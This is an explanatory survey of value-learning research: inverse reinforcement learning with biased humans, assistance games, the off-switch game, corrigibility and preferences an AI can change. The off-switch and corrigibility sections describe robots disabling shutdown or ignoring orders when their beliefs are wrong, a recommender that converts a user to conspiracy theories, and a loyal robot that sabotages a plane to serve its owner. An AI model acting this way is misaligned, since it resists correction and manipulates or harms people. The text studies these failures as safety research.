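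### Naming the mistakes in advance

One way to supply the missing assumption is to tell the machine which mistakes to look for. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman chose false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, partly because some people smoke every day and wish they didn't. Their program treats each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and self-knowledge as a hypothesis and uses Bayes's rule to assign it a probability.

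The program observes simulated walkers looking for lunch. One takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An identical doughnut shop was closer to the starting point, so someone who had wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone there. The program infers that the walker is either very erratic or naive about temptation. If naive, the walker prefers the café to doughnuts, but not by much, because otherwise being near the shop would not have changed the walker's choice. Another walker takes a long detour that avoids the shop. If the program isn't given this walker's beliefs, it also includes the possibility that the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

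In the main test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as random error.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people, and 54 per cent of them said that the walker preferred the café. They take this as support, but a split of 27 to 23 is what we might expect by chance. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations involving temptation highest, but they had already seen the walker choose the café twice before. When people lacked that history and weren't sure what the walkers knew, they more often explained the routes by false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the program ranked the explanations similarly.

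The normative assumption here is that a meal's true value is its value before discounting, so whatever impatience adds is a mistake. Under this assumption, when Carl's morning and evening preferences conflict, the morning ones are right by definition. Human judges can't confirm the assumption, since their agreement with the program may show only that they share it. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

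### Learning the planner from examples

People have far more biases than anyone has listed, and a machine that assumes the wrong one can do as badly as a machine that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

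Shah and colleagues instead use a neural network to learn the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate the backwards calculation of Q. To fit the behaviour better, the program can adjust the network's settings, the reward function, or both at once.

They had to add assumptions to get round the impossibility result. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so they used one network for all of them. The sign-reversed pair also satisfies that assumption, so they tried two more. In one version, the program learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, the program had no known rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal choosers, then adjusted the planner and the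 rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

The tests placed twelve kinds of simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. These included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who overestimated or underestimated their control, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column shows how often each method predicted what the demonstrator would do after the walls moved.

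| Method | Score, average of all 12 demonstrators | Score, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner and rewards learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
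| Planner and rewards learned with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choice | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The fifth row illustrates the impossibility theorem. With nothing to keep it close to reasonable behaviour, the program predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other method, but the reward function it inferred was almost worthless. Choosing a method by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the worst one. The exact planner predicted only a quarter of the actions, partly because several actions were often equally good, but it recovered nearly all the value.

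Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning a person's biases was much smaller than the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner, but the two look closer in their figures. Learning the planner from known rewards scored about 10 points more on average than assuming Boltzmann rationality, while using the network lowered the score by about 11 points when the demonstrator was optimal. The exact planner also did well only when its assumption about the demonstrator was roughly true. When the demonstrator chose with Boltzmann noise, the planner's score fell to 8.7 per cent.

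Both versions depend on normative assumptions that are hard to satisfy or control. The version with known rewards requires someone to know what people want in thousands of tasks. Economists have a similar requirement. Rawat and Rust explain that choices can't reveal both preferences and beliefs without further restrictions, and that knowing the rewards helps to identify the beliefs. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of one and so should be worth twice as much. But that holds only for people who treat probabilities consistently, and many don't.

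In the version with a near-optimal start, how close the learned planner stays to the optimal one depends on technical settings such as the length of training. Shah told Filan that this was the first approach that came to mind, and agreed that penalising departures from the optimal planner would have been easier to control. The settings may not matter for a shopping assistant, but they would help determine whether the machine treats Carl's smoking as a preference or a lapse.

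### When mistakes are informative

Although people's mistakes can make their values harder to infer, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a mistake can also reveal values the machine couldn't infer from perfect choices, if the machine knows exactly what kind of mistake it is.

They created eight kinds of irrational chooser, each by altering one part of the calculation that produces optimal choices. For example, changing the transition probabilities produced choosers who were too optimistic or who overestimated their control, and cutting off later rewards produced short-sighted ones. They simulated each kind at various strengths in 20 small random environments, where the program had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. After 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight kinds revealed more about the reward function than a perfect chooser did,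 at least at their most informative strength, and optimists revealed the most.

An example with simulated drivers shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges smoothly into a gap, whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges. Chan and colleagues tested whether a program could infer which of four possible reward functions a driver had. When drivers planned seven steps ahead, the program typically gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent, the same as guessing. When they planned three steps ahead, the figure was 50 per cent.

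We saw a milder case of this with Ana, whose occasional slips revealed how much she valued coffee. If she had been perfectly consistent, her choices would have given only a lower limit. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems, a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely.

The program made these gains when it knew the bias and its strength. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. Approximate knowledge of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A program that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a program that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. These results don't show that people's actual irrationality helps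 a program infer what they value, because the comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and real people have mixtures of biases at various strengths.

Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer. In a simulation, the researcher decides what is value and what is bias. That decision matters for prospect bias, the one kind of irrationality that never helped. They model it by shrinking large gains and losses and then multiplying the losses by a constant. Someone with this bias and a given reward function therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose rewards are the altered numbers. A person who turns down an even bet because losing would hurt more than winning would please may be making a mistake or acting on their values.

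### People who are still learning what they like

All these methods assume that the person already knows what they want and has settled habits, good or bad, for getting it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, a viewer tries films of every kind before finding out that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoy them, and has to infer the viewer's tastes while the viewer is still discovering them.

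What the system can learn depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that we know only that the viewer has *no regret*, in the technical sense that their total shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, grows more slowly than the number of choices. For example, if the shortfall is 10 after 100 films and 100 after 10,000, the average per film has dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. The system can then find the viewer's favourite with a simple rule, which is to assume that the last film they chose is the one they like best. If each film's reward lies between 0 and 1, the rule's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the viewer's.

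Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the system isn't guaranteed to learn anything more. Consider a viewer who watches thrillers every night. They may like every kind of film equally, or they may like only thrillers. Either way, they have no regret and the system observes the same choices. Whatever it estimates each night, the estimate must be far from correct for at least one of these viewers, so its total error grows in proportion to the number of nights.

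Now suppose that the viewer chooses with Boltzmann noise, based on estimates of their own tastes that become accurate over time. The viewer now picks less-liked films often enough for the system to infer the rewards from how often each kind of film appears. Say the viewer's first 30 films are spread evenly over thrillers, comedies and documentaries, and after that the viewer settles into choosing them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the true reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by ln 2, or 0.69. The system estimates this difference as 0.52 after 100 films, because it still counts the first 30, and as 0.68 after 1,000.

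| What the system has to get right | Viewer with no regret | Viewer with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the rewards imply | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Every reward, apart from the zero point | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The guarantee below the two conjectures becomes weak if the viewer hardly ever chooses some kind of film. The conjectured bounds would avoid this weakness, which makes the conjectures less odd than they look beside the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the system to know β.

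The normative assumption is that people's choices move towards what they truly value. That seems right for films. But suppose Carl coughed through his first cigarettes, smoked rarely for a month, and then settled into smoking 90 per cent of the time. A system built on this assumption would infer that he was learning what he liked and found that he liked smoking. If he really dislikes it, every cigarette adds to his regret and the guarantees don't apply to him, but a system that never observes his rewards can't detect this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of learner captures the limits of human reasoning.

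### Foresight that varies with the situation

People also plan further ahead in some situations than in others, for instance when they have more time. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built this into adversarial IRL. Their program trains several policies that share a reward function. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The normative assumption is that a person has the same values in every situation, so any difference in behaviour between the policies comes from how far ahead the person looks.

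They tested the program on recordings of two simulated traffic games, one in which 52 people crossed roads on foot and one in which 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. On episodes not used in training, it predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 per cent of the drivers', compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for standard adversarial IRL. A version that kept the same mix of policies throughout each episode predicted 61.7 and 67.5 per cent, so letting foresight vary with the situation accounts for part of the gain. Plain imitation, which infers no values, was the most accurate, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent.

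It isn't clear that the program measures foresight. Pedestrians whose inferred foresight varied less reported more anxiety, but the link was weak and no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues controlled for how well people had played. On the motorway, the measure of how much people's foresight changed near other cars gave quite different results when the researchers retrained the program.

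The inferred values hardly changed. The new reward functions had a correlation of about 0.75 with those of standard adversarial IRL for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, nearly as high as the correlation between two runs of the new program. This similarity is only somewhat reassuring, because the program gave all the policies equal weight while it was learning the reward function. It estimated how people's foresight varied only afterwards, when the reward function and the policies were already fixed, so those estimates could not correct the inferred values.

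## Does it help if the machine can ask questions and stays uncertain?

In nearly all the methods so far, the person acts as if nobody were watching and the machine only observes, which wastes information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. If Ana knows that a robot is learning from her, she can show it where she keeps the spare beans and warn it not to leave the pot on the hot plate. The robot can ask what the button marked with a puff of steam does, or try making a cup while she watches.

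### Why the best demonstration may not be the best performance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formally defined this kind of cooperation as an *assistance game*, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is an MDP with two players, a human and a robot, each with their own actions. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The robot can earn more for both of them if it knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the game has no separate reward for either.

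In the main example, a human makes two items, then a robot makes many more on its own. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

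| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples are worth more to the human by themselves. But a robot that sees them learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes only staples. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less to the human, but it shows the robot that the two items are worth about the same. This is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

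People who understand how a robot learns therefore have a reason to break its assumption that they are simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on 500 random reward functions, with simulated demonstrators steering a robot around a grid. In the case they illustrate, an expert who was simply doing the task well went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while a demonstrator who was trying to teach visited both good spots. The robot, which used maximum entropy IRL, estimated the rewards better and earned more after the teaching. But these simulated teachers knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running, which Ana would have to guess.

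### A robot that cannot take a hint

A robot that ignores the possibility of teaching may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and a person and a robot will each add one. The target is either shape A, which needs the next block at the side, or shape B, which needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

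The person wants A and puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that the person is working as if alone, it treats this move as certain under A and 50 per cent likely under B, so the odds of A double. If the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of B, it still considers B more likely and completes B. Putting the block on top would also have led to B, so the person has no move that produces the right shape.

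Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chooses moves to be understood. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that rules out A, so a block at the side must mean A. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Other researchers had worried that a robot like this depends too much on its model of the person, who may not be trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even an inaccurate model makes the robot respond more strongly to what the person does. This gives an attentive person more control, but someone who wants B and puts the block at the side without thinking about the robot would probably get A.

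### The off switch

Sometimes the most useful question a robot can ask is whether to go ahead. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and can switch the robot off, which is worth 0. The robot can either disable the switch and act at once, or announce its plan and wait.

- **Acting** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
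- **Deferring to a human who never errs** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops only the bad action.
- **Deferring to a human who errs with probability p** is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

Deferring is no longer better than acting once p reaches 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is bad. In general, if the action is good with probability q, acting is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10q − 10p. When q is above one half, deferring is better only if p is less than 1 − q. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good should therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

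Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action might be good or might be bad. For people who make mistakes, they assumed that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

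σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The human overrules the robot by going against its best guess. Uncertainty favours deferring only if the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler's decisions carry almost no information, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

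Later work relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers several kinds of limited rationality and confirms that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants.

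Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it bad at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available. They also acknowledge that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the truth elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. In the example, that would be worth 6, more than the robot would get by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake.

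### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

Suppose the human in the example errs 5 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth 5.5. If the robot wrongly believes that the human errs half the time, it disables the switch and gets 2. It also disables the switch if it is right about the human but its programmers set its prior that the action is good at 97 per cent instead of 60. Either error removes the protection, and nothing in the robot's calculation reveals it.

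Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the human's reward function from the orders, and does what it then judges best. If the human sometimes gives the wrong order and the robot's model is right, the robot gets more reward than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, a robot whose model left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

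Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. They also recommend estimating the reward function by maximum likelihood, which means the robot ignores any prior and picks the reward function that makes the orders most probable. A wrong β then doesn't change what the robot does. Their third suggestion is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen to obey if that order had been its only evidence. Almost any single order is the best one under some reward function, so the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the robot is probably missing features and should keep obeying. This test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

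*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers errors that such a test wouldn't catch. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot counts the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human orders, since it expects at least 2. In 5 per cent of games the human loses 50 as a result, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average, whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot prefers the risky action under every reward function it considers, so the human's attempt to switch it off gives it no reason to stop.

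If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey also shows how the trial period can fail. If a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always carries out the bad one, the robot will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial and do harm afterwards.

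These examples don't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are right. However, people most need an off switch when something in the design has gone wrong, and the theorem offers no protection against errors that the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover. Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) goes further, objecting that the off-switch result applies only to a machine already trying to maximise a human's reward, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing the modified goal will accept correction.

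### Preferences the machine can change

In an assistance game, θ never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it depend on what the machine does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would value the first at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would value each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises Bob's total reward, judging each step by his values at the time, will convert him.

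Asking more questions would not settle what the system should do, because Bob's answer depends on whether it asks him before or after he comes to like conspiracy theories. More data would not settle it either, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already has both of Bob's reward functions and an exact model of how he moves between them. A machine that treated θ as fixed would do even worse, since it might infer from Bob's enthusiasm after the change that he had always liked conspiracy theories.

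They compared eight answers to the question of whose reward should count, and found a flaw in each.

| What the machine maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person feels it at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Reward as judged by the person at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Reward as judged by the person at the start | They can't change their mind |
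| Reward as judged by the person they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help them improve on that |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how the person develops | The machine may be unable to do anything useful |
| Immediate reward only | The machine may offer clickbait |
| Reward as judged by one "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
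| Only what leaves every version of the person at least as well off as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The third answer can also lead a machine to change people, even though it sounds safe. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he will hate the life once he has it. A machine that followed his original wishes would push him to become a poet and keep him one even after he came to hate it.

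Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead won't convert Bob, since it would receive only the −100. But it will choose clickbait, which pleases people now and loses their trust later. A system that plans further ahead takes that loss into account, but it also finds converting Bob worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a machine that does very little or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and in total, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Designers would still have to choose the baseline, which is hard to define for people who use such systems every day. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative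 AI Risks* (2026), repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure as well as a stable preference, and what someone asks an AI assistant next may partly reflect its previous replies.

### From a handful of goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the robot has to plan for every θ that might be true and for everything it might learn later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot can base its choices on the current state and its current beliefs about θ, without remembering how it came to hold them, but the calculation was still enormous. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, the games researchers studied had fewer than 20 possible goals.

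Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search depends on what the other player will do and what each result is worth, and the assistant knows neither. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the person's next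 action and which type of block belongs in each position, and the search uses these predictions instead. The network also suggests moves and estimates how well things are going.

The assistant also needed a model of people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models with the recordings. The model based on Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions worst and built far too fast, finishing 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. Models that copied the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise used a policy copied from the recordings to guide a search for good moves. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as pure copying and finished 44 per cent in five minutes.

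The table shows how this simulated builder did with different assistants.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

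This is strong evidence that an assistant can act usefully while it is still unsure of the goal. It is weaker evidence about learning human values, because the researchers gave each person the plan and displayed it on the screen, so everyone knew exactly what they wanted and the assistant could not change it. Better algorithms also have limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. Their reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

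### Asking in words

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and a hidden description of the user's task as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea without training. Its assistant lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could do the task after hearing them. It asks the question only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort of reading and answering it. When users can easily correct a mistake afterwards, the assistant often goes ahead without asking.

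On household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models did not weigh questions this way, and they generally asked fewer as they used more reasoning effort.

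Other tests have found that language models are poor judges of when to ask. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models that handle both images and text to ask for clarification whenever they were unsure what a description referred to. Even in simple games, the models often failed to do so. The models in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) asked more when they were less certain, but their uncertainty didn't match their actual mistakes closely enough to show when a question was needed.

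The users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments were language models prompted to play a person with a particular wish. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants given this role imitate real users poorly. For example, they rarely end a conversation, and larger models were not consistently better. An assistant that has learned when to question simulated users may therefore have the wrong model of how real users behave.

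## What should a machine learn from people who act wrongly?

Dan wants his neighbour's roses dead. At night he sprays them with what he thinks is weedkiller, but he mixes up the bottles in his shed, and four times out of five he sprays plant food. A machine that assumes he knows which bottle he is holding will infer that he likes the roses. A machine whose model of people allows for such mistakes will infer that he wants them dead. If its purpose is to realise Dan's values, it will help him kill the roses by labelling the bottles.

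Most of the methods so far are designed to infer what people want despite their mistakes, and that is the right approach for many poor role models. Some people lack skill, like a chess player who tries to win but loses. Others fail by their own standards. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of an angry adult who slaps a ten-year-old and may regret it at once. A machine should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control. The anger can even be useful evidence, since a parent who loses their temper because a child won't do her homework shows how much they want her to do well at school.

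Correcting for error helps with the chess player and with the adult who regrets the slap, because what they want is better than what they did. Dan wants to harm the roses and fails only because he makes mistakes, so a machine that corrected for his errors would learn to harm them.

A machine also has to work out which kind of person it is watching. Russell says it should attribute the slap to anger "typically, although not in all cases". An apology afterwards is some evidence of regret, but someone who hits their child every week may apologise each time. The models of specific biases described earlier don't settle this, because they separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, and either can be harmful.

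### What people do and what they should do

In the Slate article *How to Be Good*, Elkus (2016) objected that the question is which humans ought to decide the values machines follow, not whether machines can obey human values. He asked whether a machine could learn about American race relations by watching *The Birth of a Nation*, a silent film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. In the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, the lawyer Matt Scherer thought Elkus had caricatured Russell but had still found a real problem.

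Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, replied that a machine could watch every film, read the reviews and follow how public reactions changed over the years. It would then learn that many people came to condemn this film. But applauding a film and condemning it are both human behavior. The machine would need a reason to trust later critics over earlier audiences, and a record of their reactions doesn't provide one.

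Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate the objection with a simulated shop. A shopper has $50, and a trinket costs $30 but is worth $60 to them. Paying for it brings a reward of 30. Stealing it brings 60, minus a penalty of 100 if they are caught. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, stealing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 per cent. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a machine that applies IRL to such shoppers will learn to shoplift.

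That conclusion holds only if the machine adopts the shopper's reward function as its own. Russell replies that it shouldn't, just as the household robot shouldn't start wanting coffee. *Human Compatible* points out that criminologists don't become criminals by studying them. It gives the example of an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university education. A machine that watches him should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for a way to help that doesn't harm anyone else. Russell also switched from writing about "values" to writing about "preferences", partly to avoid the impression that the machine absorbs anyone's morals.

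This answers the worry about imitation, but the official is a convenient example because he takes bribes for an innocent purpose, to pay university fees. He might take the same bribes to buy a boat, or because he enjoys making people beg. His spending would help to rule out the boat. The enjoyment would be harder to rule out, and a machine that got this wrong might pay the fees only for him to keep asking for bribes.

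The reply also doesn't protect the shopkeeper, whose losses don't appear in the shopper's reward function. A machine working for the shopper would steal the trinket for them, even with no use for it itself, and would probably be a better thief. Russell makes the same point with a robot that is loyal only to its owner, Harriet. She has arranged to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so the robot fakes a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Making Harriet legally liable would only give the robot a reason to avoid detection. Even a robot that stayed within the law would push into queues, and would walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Russell concludes that a machine must consider everyone its actions affect. It would then have to consider Dan's neighbour, but also Dan's wish to see the roses die.

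Good conduct can mislead a machine as well. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, worries more about norms that depend on the past than about bad behaviour, since he doubts that even IRL's supporters would rely on observation alone. For example, whether you owe rent today depends on whether you have already paid this month, and a machine whose states leave that out can't represent the rule. Arnold and colleagues prove this for a small MDP in which the right action in one state alternates between two options. For any reward function defined on those states, some fixed policy is optimal, and a fixed policy breaks the norms half the time.

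People who act on principle cause a related problem. Suppose someone votes in an election that isn't close, because they ask themselves what would happen if nobody voted. A machine that accounts only for consequences would infer that they care enormously about a tiny chance of changing the result. Salonia (2024), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, models people who choose this way and warns that inferring their preferences from their choices can mislead.

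Arnold and colleagues recommend giving machines explicit norms, written in logic, and letting them pursue rewards only within those norms. The norms would keep a robot from shoplifting, and people could inspect and correct them. Elkus's question remains, because someone has to choose the norms or choose whose conduct the machine learns them from.

### Filtering out bad preferences

Russell hoped at first to find a filter that didn't require anyone to list forbidden values. In the 2017 paper, he suggested borrowing a test from Immanuel Kant, who held that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. A reward function that gives the well-being of others little or negative weight would fail this test, because if everybody had it, "no one would obtain much reward".

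In *Human Compatible*, Russell draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted society to satisfy people's preferences except those that arise from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Harsanyi argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. Russell thinks designers could reasonably put "a (cautious) thumb on the scales" against such preferences.

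We can compare the two filters using a simple model, also from his book. Alice's reward is her own well-being plus C times Bob's, where C measures how much she cares about him. A machine that serves them both maximises the sum of their rewards. If Bob is indifferent to Alice, his well-being has a weight of 1 + C in that sum, 1 from his own reward and C from hers. The values of C in the table are invented.

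| Alice's attitude to Bob | C | Weight on Bob's well-being, no filter | Weight on Bob's well-being, Harsanyi's filter | Each person's reward if both felt this way and had a well-being of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Envious | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cruel | −2 | −1 | 1 | −10 |

If Alice is cruel enough, a machine that serves her without a filter will try to make Bob worse off, even though it counts his reward equally with hers. Harsanyi's filter replaces any negative C with zero, which restores Bob's full weight.

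The last column is a rough version of the Kantian test. Cruelty towards everyone clearly fails it, but cruelty towards a few people may pass. Suppose everyone in a town of a thousand wants the same ten residents to suffer and wishes the rest well, and the ten themselves share this preference. The other 990 could still get plenty of reward, so the preference passes.

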